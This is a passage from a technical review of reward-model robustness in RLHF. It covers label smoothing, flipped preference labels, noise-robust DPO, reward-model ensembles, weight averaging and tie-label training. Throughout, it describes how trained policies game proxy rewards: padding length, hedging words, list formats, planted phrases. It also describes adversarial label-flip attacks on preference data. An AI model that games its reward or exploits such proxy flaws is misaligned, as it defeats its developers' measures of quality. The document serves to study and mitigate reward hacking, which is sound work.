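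Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the test loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. The researchers then trained policies with PPO, using each method's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss so that extra passes wouldn't put the ordinary reward model at a disadvantage. Gold reward declined within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept growing with the smoothed one.

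They repeated the experiment on a dataset of Reddit summaries. There the ordinary reward model's test accuracy hardly dropped. The two methods differed little in loss or accuracy, but the policies' gold rewards still differed significantly. This shows why accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

These are probably the most encouraging results for any kind of label softening, because they measure gold reward during optimization. They still leave room for doubt:

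- Zhu and colleagues describe the PPO results by training step. Softer labels tend to give smaller rewards, so the two policies may have been at different KL distances at the same step. The weight on the KL penalty was 0.001 for both.
- They didn't include uniform smoothing or a penalty on the scores, either of which might have done as well.
- The labels came from one gold model with random noise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overoptimization. If every annotator favors long answers, the model's predictions will favor them too, and moving labels towards those predictions won't help.

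The paper plots gold reward against KL in a bandit problem with 10 and 20 arms. As KL grew, the smoothed reward led to the best arm, and so did a "pessimistic" method that subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the scores of rarely compared arms, whereas maximum likelihood overoptimized. The comparison used one random seed and a problem designed to make maximum likelihood fail.

A second version of the algorithm leaves the labels unchanged and gives less weight to pairs on which the model is unsure. In theory it can recover the true gaps with unlimited data, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse.

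### Smoothing according to confidence

The confidence-aware method of Huang, Sharma and Mao also uses the model's predictions, but to choose the smoothing rate ε. The rate is 0.48 when the better response wins 60% of the time and 0.095 when it wins 95% of the time.

Confidence-aware smoothing treats suspect labels quite differently from Iterative Data Smoothing. Suppose the model gives the rejected response a 95% chance of winning. Confidence-aware smoothing still trains towards a target of about 0.9 for the labelled winner, because ε is small when the model is confident. Iterative Data Smoothing would reverse the label within two rounds. Reversing the label makes sense if it is a mistake, but if the model's probabilities are right, it makes sense to keep it, since one label in twenty should contradict a 95% prediction.

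The theory predicts only a more accurate gradient, which could help a reward model learn faster from few labels. It does not bound the reward model's scores for responses unlike the training data, so it gives no particular reason to expect less exploitation.

### Direct preference methods under noise

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives a simpler test of uniform smoothing because the policy trains directly on the smoothed loss, called conservative DPO. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

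*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares conservative and robust DPO on UltraFeedback at three flip rates, using Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Both losses used the true flip rate as ε. The opponent was a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the noise did no harm:

| Runs | Loss | First flip rate | Second | Third |
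|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Conservative (smoothing) | 32.7% | 29.5% | 25.7% |
| First set | Robust | 34.1% | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| Second set | Conservative (smoothing) | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Second set | Robust | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

As the mathematics predicts, smoothing did worse than the unbiased correction every time, by about a point in the first set and by 5 to 10 points in the second. But a low win rate could mean either that the policy learned bad behavior or that it hardly changed, and smoothing limits how far a DPO policy changes.

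Im and Li studied DPO's logistic loss, a squared loss and a hinge loss, all without smoothing. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on sets of statements about an AI's character, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five points. The model's tolerance for flipped labels depended on how far apart its internal representations of the two kinds of statement were. For "willingness to make acausal trades" the distance was 18.3, and accuracy held up until the flip rate was fairly high. For "desire to remove safety precautions" it was 5.1, and accuracy fell sooner. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets more widely and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and tolerated less noise.

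Their theorem similarly shows that when the two kinds of statement overlap, the number of pairs needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem covers a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't need the usual assumption that the model has reached its lowest loss.

Flips look less dangerous in these results than in the policy experiments, but the task is much easier. In Im and Li's theoretical setup, the model chooses between two one-token answers, so it cannot invent a response that exploits an error. Their experiments measure accuracy on held-out statements, not gold reward. They leave noise-robust versions of DPO and online reinforcement learning to future work.

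Newer methods no longer use a single ε. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. When that probability is zero, the gradient is the same as in ordinary DPO. At one half the pair has no influence, and above one half the gradient reverses, so training favors the response the annotator rejected. If the policy is already very confident in the annotator's choice, the reversed gradient is close to zero, which limits the damage from a bad estimate.

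Methods designed for random noise can also fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) found that one loss did well under random flips but not when an attacker chose which labels to reverse. The loss cancels label errors on average only if the flips are independent, and the attacker's aren't. Another method gives more weight to easy pairs, so it can amplify the wrong signal if an attacker reverses their labels. Annotators' shared biases also concentrate errors in particular kinds of pairs, though not as a deliberate attack.

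### Has uniform smoothing worked on its own?

The three experiments that softened labels and then trained a policy with PPO differ in what they can show:

| Experiment | Softening | Softening tested alone | Measure of quality | Matched KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Same ε on every pair | Yes | Gold reward from a sentiment classifier | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Different for each pair | No, it also corrected labels and set wider gaps | GPT-4's judgments | No |
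| Zhu and colleagues | Different for each pair | No, it also reversed labels | Gold reward from a larger model | Only in the bandit |

Of the three PPO runs, only Chowdhury and colleagues' favors uniform smoothing by itself. The unbiased loss still did better in that run, and because 40% of the labels were flipped, the result is weak evidence about whether a developer with ordinary preference data should smooth the labels.

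*RRPO* uses label smoothing with a fixed ε in a reward model meant to resist hacking. It combines smoothing with two other regularizers while fine-tuning on a small set of human annotations, so any benefit to the policy could have come from the other regularizers or the new data.

Most other support for fixed smoothing concerns accuracy. In *GRAM*, ordinary smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test set and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another, while the paper's own version of smoothing reached 70.6% and 83.6%. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained reward models for music first on AI-generated labels and then on human ones. Smoothing raised their final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the request. Without smoothing, the first stage helped little. Smoothing also made the choice of checkpoint less important, since accuracy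 stayed within about a point of 75.3% from step 2,000 to step 20,000. These results are a good reason to smooth labels from an unreliable source, whether or not smoothing makes the reward model safer to optimize.

KL distance may also be harder to predict than the smaller reward gaps suggest. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on clean labels and on labels with 30% flipped, then optimized a policy against each with PPO. The policy trained against the noisy reward model moved further from its starting point than the other policy, although smaller reward gaps should have kept it closer. Its win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for the policy trained against the clean reward model. The flips may have created errors that the policy could exploit, or PPO may have rescaled the rewards. Label smoothing might not have had this effect, because it adds no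 wrong labels, but the experiment didn't include it.

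## Do ensembles protect against noisy labels, and does noise help ensembles?

An ensemble of reward models reduces some of the harm from noisy labels, especially when it scores responses cautiously. The evidence that noise improves ensembles is much weaker. Ensembles have a larger advantage over single reward models when the labels are noisy, but this is probably because noise makes the single models so much worse.

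### What each scoring rule can catch

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean less λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to invented scores from five members, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less 0.5 × variance |
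|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −9.1 |
| Excellent answer that one member underrates | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Bad answer that every member overrates | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the bad answer above the ordinary one because one member scores it far too high. The two cautious rules reject the bad answer, but they also reject the excellent answer because one member scores it low. No rule catches the last answer, because the members' scores agree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also tried the median, which handles both one-member errors here and fails only when at least three members share a mistake.

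Taking the minimum of the members' scores is more cautious than taking the mean, but it makes the combined score less precise. If five members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the error variance of the mean is a fifth of a single member's, while that of the minimum is about 45% of it. The minimum is therefore a worse estimate when no member has given an abnormally high score.

The cautious rules also require scores on a common baseline. Because the Bradley–Terry loss ignores any constant added to every score for a prompt, members can end up with different constants. If one member scores everything 10 points lower than the others, the minimum will nearly always be that member's score, and the ensemble effectively becomes a single reward model. Different constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent the problem by adding a small penalty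 on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that developers often overlook this step and so measure disagreement that isn't real.

Label noise can also weaken an ensemble's variance penalty by shrinking the scores. If flipped labels halve every score, the mean halves but the variance falls to a quarter, so the same λ penalizes disagreement half as much relative to the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the standard deviation, which halves along with the mean.

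### Ensembles trained on flipped labels

Coste and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design, with the 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* as the gold model. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labeled 46,000 training pairs, and the proxies were trained either on those labels or on a version with 25% of them flipped. A smaller test flipped 35%. All five members of an ensemble made five passes over the same labels, including the same flips.

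With 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter were flipped. Ensembles that used the minimum or a variance penalty did not overoptimize in either case. Those that used the mean did overoptimize with flipped labels but finished close behind, beating the single models on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

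PPO was a harder test because, without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, with no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on flipped labels needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The cautious ensembles also stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. Results with 35% flips were similar.

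Caution mattered more in PPO than in best-of-n. The table shows how often each ensemble's final answer beat a single model's, by gold score, with 25% of labels flipped:

| Proxy size and method | Mean | Mean less 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

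This makes sense because best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy writes, while PPO can move towards whatever one ensemble member overrates. With the smallest proxy reward models, averaging the ensemble's scores gave almost no advantage over a single model under PPO.

Low validation loss didn't identify the reward models that would resist overoptimization. Among five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suspicion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, although the losses differed only slightly.

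The ensembles' gold scores also don't measure accuracy. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a more orderly answer but put the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

### Did noise help, or leave more damage to repair?

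The case for noise helping starts from the members' disagreement. Coste and colleagues tracked the variance among the members' scores during PPO:

| Training labels | Variance at the start | Growth when optimizing the mean | Growth with a variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Small | Almost threefold | Slight |
| 25% flipped | Much larger | About 2.5-fold | About 20% |

The ensemble members were trained on the same flipped labels, so different flips can't explain their disagreement. Contradictory labels probably constrained the scores less, so the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples had more influence. More disagreement makes the variance penalty larger, and the penalty did keep the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

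But much of the extra disagreement was there before the policy changed. Disagreement is a useful warning if it rises where the scores are wrong. When the ensemble's scores were averaged, disagreement rose by a slightly smaller proportion with noisy labels than with clean ones. Noise seems to have raised the baseline level of disagreement more than it improved the warning.

The larger percentage gain doesn't show that noise helped either, because it starts from a lower base. Suppose a single model trained on clean labels ends with a gold reward of 1.00 and the clean ensemble gains 30%, ending at 1.30. A noisy ensemble that gains 75% would reach 1.30 only if the noisy single model had ended at about 0.74 or above. Coste and colleagues plot the final gold rewards but don't tabulate them by noise level.

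Their other results suggest that noise mostly created the problem that the ensembles solved. When they reproduced Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves, they flipped 25% of the labels "to highlight overoptimization", because it was hard to observe otherwise at the sample sizes they could use. The win rates also changed little with noise. Under best-of-n, the ensemble with the variance penalty beat single models on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and 58.2% with flipped labels. Under PPO, the figures were 60.2% and 63.0%, with margins of error of about three points. A later study that reused their design found more reward hacking with the same flip rate.

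### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) allows a more direct comparison of clean and noisy labels. The method fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model and averages their weights to make a single network. This works because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned networks close enough that weights between theirs also give good reward models. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than one reward model, whereas an ordinary ensemble has to run all its members.

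In one experiment, small reward models were trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts using labels from a larger language model, with 25% of the labels swapped. Their accuracy on pairs from new policies was roughly 71%, compared with 76% after training on clean labels. The reward models trained on swapped labels also reproduced almost half of the swapped labels in their training set. Their accuracy on held-out pairs was about 77%, so ordinary mistakes would account for matching only about 23% of the swapped labels. Much of the rest was presumably memorization.

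Averaging the scores of two such networks preserved most of their memorization of wrong labels. Averaging their weights instead reduced it by at most about 6 percentage points, so many wrong labels were still memorized. Weight averaging also raised accuracy on pairs from new policies by at most about 2 points.

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference between averaging scores and averaging weights with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer detects features of a response, and the second weights them. Suppose a training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. Each run's score counts the feature fully if the run learned it and not at all otherwise, so averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a strength of pⱼ. Averaging the weights instead shrinks the feature to pⱼ in each layer, and the layers multiply to give pⱼ². A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength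 under both methods. If only a fifth of runs learn a feature, perhaps because it fits a few wrong labels, its strength falls to 0.2 in the score ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged network.

The argument depends on the runs learning different spurious patterns. All the runs saw the same swapped labels, so a pattern that is easy to learn from those labels could have a pⱼ near 1, and squaring it would barely reduce it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for bias, since the averaged reward model will probably rely on length if every individual model does.

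A larger reward model supplied a "control reward", which served as the gold reward in their optimization tests. The gains over the best single model were again larger with noise:

| Best-of-n test | Largest gain from averaging, clean labels | Largest gain from averaging, 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 summaries from a PaLM policy | About 0.14 | About 0.25 |
| Up to 1,000 summaries from a T5 policy | About 0.35 | About 0.6 |

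The total reward was nevertheless lower with noise. In the best-of-n test with 8 summaries, the highest control reward was above 5.6 with clean labels and below 5.5 with swapped ones. These results are comparable because they use the same n and therefore have the same KL distance. In reinforcement learning the gap was wider, with peaks above 10 for clean labels and below 8 for swapped ones, but the noisy runs used a KL penalty more than three times as strong. The best-of-n result supports the simpler explanation that noise left more errors for averaging to reduce.

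The paper's best-known figure, a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained with a single reward model, comes from clean labels, so it isn't evidence about noise. The comparison also uses the averaged model's policy after 3,500 steps and the single model's after 3,000. In those clean runs, averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but didn't raise the peak. Similarly, in Fu and colleagues' test, weight averaging made the final policy far better but didn't improve its best checkpoint.

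Ramé and colleagues' comparison with score ensembles is also limited. To keep costs down, they used an ensemble of two members and took only the mean of their scores. They didn't test whether averaged weights would beat a five-member score ensemble with a variance penalty, which did well for Coste and colleagues.

### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much these mistakes differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task. Two of the tasks used human preferences, and the researchers added no label noise.

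The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 26% if they didn't. Models with the same pretraining also overrated each other's choices.

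Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In the best-of-64 test, averaging the members' scores beat the starting policy on 90.0% of summaries with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. Using the minimum score instead did slightly worse, at 88.3% with separate pretraining and 86.8% with shared. With the smallest reward models, however, cautious rules such as the minimum did slightly better than the mean on summaries.

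The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining, so they belong to the weaker kind. When Eisenstein and colleagues optimized policies with PPO, these ensembles often failed to stop overoptimization. The table shows the reward on Reddit summaries from a larger T5 judge when the KL penalty weight fell from 0.03 to 0.01. A policy under the lighter penalty can move further, so a falling reward is a sign of overoptimization:

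| Reward model size | Single model | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 to −1.78 | −0.46 to −1.31 | −0.34 to −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 to 1.43 | 1.66 to 1.56 | 1.85 to 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 to 1.73 | 2.09 to 2.36 | 2.00 to 2.37 |

With the smallest models, even separate pretraining only made the decline smaller. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. A second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that wasn't trained on that data, detected more hacking.

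Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that ensembling had missed. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Policies trained on summary preferences wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote very short summaries and left out numbers. In each case the reward models in the ensemble all scored the change as an improvement, so the variance between their scores was little help in detecting the exploit.

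Their explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree on close comparisons near the training data, but a policy can move to responses so far from that data that every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

Flipped labels can add to these shared errors. In the earlier example of rare phrases, flips made about 65 of a thousand harmful phrases look good by chance. If five ensemble members train on the same flipped labels, they may all learn to reward those same phrases. The variance penalty and the minimum would then protect against errors that vary with the random seed, but not against errors caused by the flips.

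### Different flips for each member

A developer could avoid this by drawing a separate set of label flips for each ensemble member. The idea comes from older work on ensembles of small classifiers. Breiman (2000), in *Randomizing Outputs to Increase Prediction Accuracy*, trained each member on its own randomly altered copy of the outputs, with either class labels flipped or noise added to numerical targets. Both methods consistently beat bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data.

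Bagging also works well when the data already contains label errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) found that with substantial label noise, bagging was much better than boosting, which concentrates on examples that previous members got wrong. Bagging was also sometimes better than randomizing how each tree grows.

Flipping labels separately for each member works in such ensembles because a vote can cancel the flips. Suppose each member memorizes its own flips, which affect 25% of the training pairs. A majority of five members is then wrong on about 10% of the pairs, whereas members that share their flips would all be wrong on the same 25%. A large ensemble can make the remaining error negligible when its classifiers take little compute. Reward models take a lot, so four or five members is typical. Coste and colleagues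 saw little improvement from adding a fifth.

Even when averaging the members cancels the noise from label flips, it mostly undoes harm that the flips caused. If a reward model's scores respond roughly in proportion to its labels, the mean of many members with separate flips is close to one model trained on smoothed labels. At a flip rate of 10%, averaging five members reduces the variance added to each label from 0.09 to 0.018, while a single model trained on smoothed labels has no added variance.

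Separate flips could still be useful if the resulting disagreement revealed which scores to distrust. In the earlier example of a reward model that scores only length, with 100 training pairs and separate flips at a rate of 10%, the members' slopes would vary around 1.42 points per hundred words with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Their disagreement would grow with length, as intended, but with λ = 0.5 the penalized score would still rise until about 3,900 words. With 10,000 pairs, the members would agree so closely that the score would rise until about 390,000 words. The disagreement reflects how firmly the labels establish the slope on short answers, and contains no information about whether that slope continues on longer ones.

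No published experiment appears to have flipped labels separately for each reward model in an ensemble and then optimized a policy against the ensemble. In the nearest test, from *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) instead gave each pair a weight of either 2 or 0, with equal chance and separately for each member, so every member ignored about half the pairs. By the earlier measure of information, a member loses about as much on close pairs this way as it would from having 15% of its labels flipped.

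Researchers trained the ensemble members on labels drawn from another reward model's probabilities, which let them compare the members' disagreement with actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Randomizing the data raised the correlation slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Using disagreement to choose which pairs people should label next worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

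Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed this. Flipping labels wouldn't remove that similarity, and it would make every member less accurate.

Other methods make ensemble members differ without adding noise to the labels. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles in which each member has its own small output network that stays close to its random starting point during training. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that members made from LoRAs (small trainable adapters) were too similar to estimate uncertainty well, and added a loss term that increases the differences between the adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles nevertheless resisted reward hacking better than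 ensembles whose members differed only in a final linear layer.

A developer can also use disagreement to diversify a policy's answers instead of subtracting it from the score. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to spread its answers over the responses that different plausible rewards favor. When an ensemble of noisy judges scored answers to mathematics problems, this method was more robust than ordinary training or cautious ensembles. The noise was in the judges' verdicts during training, not in preference labels.

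### Noise in the scoring instead of the labels

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to a reward model after it has been trained. They score each response four times with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The spread of the four scores estimates uncertainty, much as disagreement between models does in an ensemble, but only one model has to be trained.

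The purpose is to stop a reward model from ranking responses that are equally good. On a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both answers are correct. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win, at −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. A policy can learn to exploit such differences.

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore sort the responses to a prompt into groups and give everyone in a group the same whole-number reward. Two responses may share a group only if the probability that their true scores lie within Δ of each other exceeds a threshold p*. With score estimates μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, that probability is

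Φ[(Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂))/s] − Φ[(−Δ − (μ₁ − μ₂))/s], where s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two of the reward models they set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If two scores differ by 6 and each has a standard deviation of 2, the probability is 0.92, so the responses can share a group.

If each standard deviation were 4 instead of 2, the probability would fall to 0.76 and the two responses could not be grouped. In general, when p* is above one half, as it was in all the paper's experiments, more uncertainty can separate two responses that lie within Δ of each other but can never group two that don't. One would expect the reverse, since an uncertain difference is a better candidate for a tie. Most of the benefit may therefore come from Δ, which amounts to ignoring small differences. Two of the paper's results fit this reading. Taking more dropout samples didn't improve performance,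 and averaging the four scores without grouping them was no better than using the raw score.

Grouping did make reward models treat more equally good answers as equal, though all four became worse at telling good answers from bad, two of them only slightly. These are percentages of answer pairs from a RewardBench 2 test with several acceptable answers per prompt:

| Reward model | Good beats bad, raw | Good beats bad, grouped | Equals treated as equal, raw | Equals treated as equal, grouped |
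|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

To test exploitation, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on deliberately flawed preference data. In 80% of the pairs the preferred response followed the instructions correctly, and in the other 20% it just used more hedging words, such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and followed instructions less well as training continued. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its accuracy. On a riddle whose answer was a casino, the raw-score policy eventually answered "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino", while the grouped-score policy answered "I am a Casino".

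They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against the four public reward models. Grouping suits GRPO, which magnifies small reward differences when responses to the same prompt score almost equally. With a light KL penalty, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose with grouping from 39.5% to 45.9% for GRM, but fell from 50.1% to 47.8% for Skywork V2. With a heavier penalty, Skywork V2's average fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs collapsed. The researchers say that grouping was never significantly worse, but they judge significance by comparing differences with the standard deviation across runs. The collapsed run raised the standard deviation to 28 points, so the 18-point fall didn't count as significant.

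The theory behind grouping assumes that a reward model's errors are small compared with the differences in quality that matter. The strongest version of the proof requires every error to be less than half the gap between neighboring levels of quality. A small bonus for hedging can meet that condition, but the 24 extra points for a padded 2,000-word answer in the length example are too large, and rounding the scores would leave that answer on top.

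## Does noise aimed at particular features work better than noise spread evenly?

Targeted noise usually works better because it can change which features raise a reward model's scores, whereas evenly spread noise mostly changes how strongly all features affect them. In several experiments, reward models trained on targeted pairs ranked altered or unfamiliar texts more accurately and selected better responses. But the best-known method worked almost as well without its tie labels.

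### One useful feature and one spurious one

Suppose a reward model scores a response as 0.4 times its quality plus 0.2 times its length, because annotators favored long answers. A policy then gains as much reward from adding two units of length as from adding one unit of quality.

Flipping 25% of the labels halves small reward gaps (the factor is 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction flipped), so the weights become 0.2 for quality and 0.1 for length. Two units of length are still worth one unit of quality, so best-of-n still picks the same response. The flips also make each label less informative. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* added 15% label noise to the reward model's training data, gold reward fell for every algorithm tested.

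A tie label on two responses that differ only in length has a different effect. If g is their reward gap, the loss is

−½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g) ≈ log 2 + g²/8,

which is lowest at g = 0. Both responses have the same quality, so the pair pulls only on the weight for length. With m such pairs for every ordinary pair, and length differences of similar size in both, that weight falls to about 0.2/(1 + m) while the weight on quality stays at 0.4. One tie per ordinary pair halves the weight on length, and nine reduce it to 0.02. The pull grows with the square of the length difference, so pairs that differ three times as much do the same job with a ninth of the number.

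This assumes that length and quality vary independently. If differences in length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, removing the weight on length raises the weight on quality from 0.4 to 0.5, because the model then uses quality to predict part of what it had predicted from length.

In the earlier example of the padded 2,000-word answer, the padding was still worth 24 points after label smoothing. Enough ties would flatten the slope and remove nearly all of those points. They would also remove the reward for extra length in very short answers, where it is a real improvement, so a developer has to be sure that a feature is spurious before tying it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on debiasing reward models, cites work by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues that proposes "tie training" against spurious correlations.

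### Responses borrowed from other prompts

It is hard to write two responses that differ only in length. RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids the problem by borrowing responses, whose differences have nothing to do with the prompt:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four from two other prompts.
2. Form all 15 possible pairs under that prompt. One is the original. In eight, one of the prompt's own responses meets a borrowed one and wins, even if annotators had rejected it. In the other six, both responses are borrowed and the label is a tie.
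3. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its probability is at least 0.2 away from the label. A tie stays only if the model gave one response a chance of 70% or more.
4. Train a new reward model on the original 700,000 pairs and the surviving ones, 2.4 million in total.

About a third of the sampled pairs passed the filter, so the ordinary model often scored one irrelevant answer much higher than another or scored relevant answers too low.

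Liu and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that reads both responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each separately. RRM raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

They then used both reward models to select or train on responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the average length of the answers in characters:

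| Policy | Ordinary, win rate | Ordinary, length | RRM, win rate | RRM, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% | 3,072 | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5% | 2,992 | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% | 2,416 | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The best-of-n results compare the two models at about the same KL. Going from 8 samples to 64 added less than 4 points with the ordinary model and 15 with RRM, which is consistent with RRM being harder to exploit. But 64 samples corresponds to a KL of only 3.2 nats, so the test doesn't show what happens under heavy optimization.

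The tie labels seem to have contributed little. When RRM was trained without them, the resulting DPO policy's win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, but its MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from pairs in which a relevant response beats an irrelevant one. Those labels are certain and mostly correct, so RRM is weak evidence for softening labels.

One possible reason is that a network can satisfy every tie and still keep its bias. It could check whether a response fits the prompt, give the same low score to all those that don't, and go on rewarding length among the rest. The two-feature model can't do this because its weight on length applies to every response. Liu and colleagues' proof that their training removes the influence of such artifacts doesn't rule out this possibility, because it assumes that what holds for borrowed responses also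 holds for ordinary pairs.

A test with a planted artifact suggests that RRM at least partly avoids the loophole. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase at random to new responses and ran best-of-n. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. Random flips couldn't have removed this artifact, because with 25% of labels flipped, responses with the phrase would still win about 75% of their comparisons and the model would still learn to reward it. RRM also places the same responses under the wrong prompts, where they lose to any relevant response and only tie with other responses taken from other prompts.

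### Editing the causes of quality

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine ties with pairs that differ in real quality. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists what makes an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these respects, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
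3. Original and rewritten pairs also appear under unrelated questions, where the label is a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome trains on those that it got wrong or was unsure about.

The ties matter because edits have side effects. If a rewrite makes an answer clearer but also longer, the reward model might credit the length. When the same two texts tie under an unrelated question, it has a reason not to. Crome adds the tie loss to the ordinary loss with equal weight. (The published formula has an extra minus sign that would widen the gaps on ties, but the description makes the intention clear.)

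The table gives accuracy for Bradley–Terry models built on Gemma 2 9B. The last test, reWordBench, alters the texts in RewardBench in ways that shouldn't change which response is better:

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Crome did slightly worse than the others on familiar pairs, so a developer who checked only those would have rejected it.

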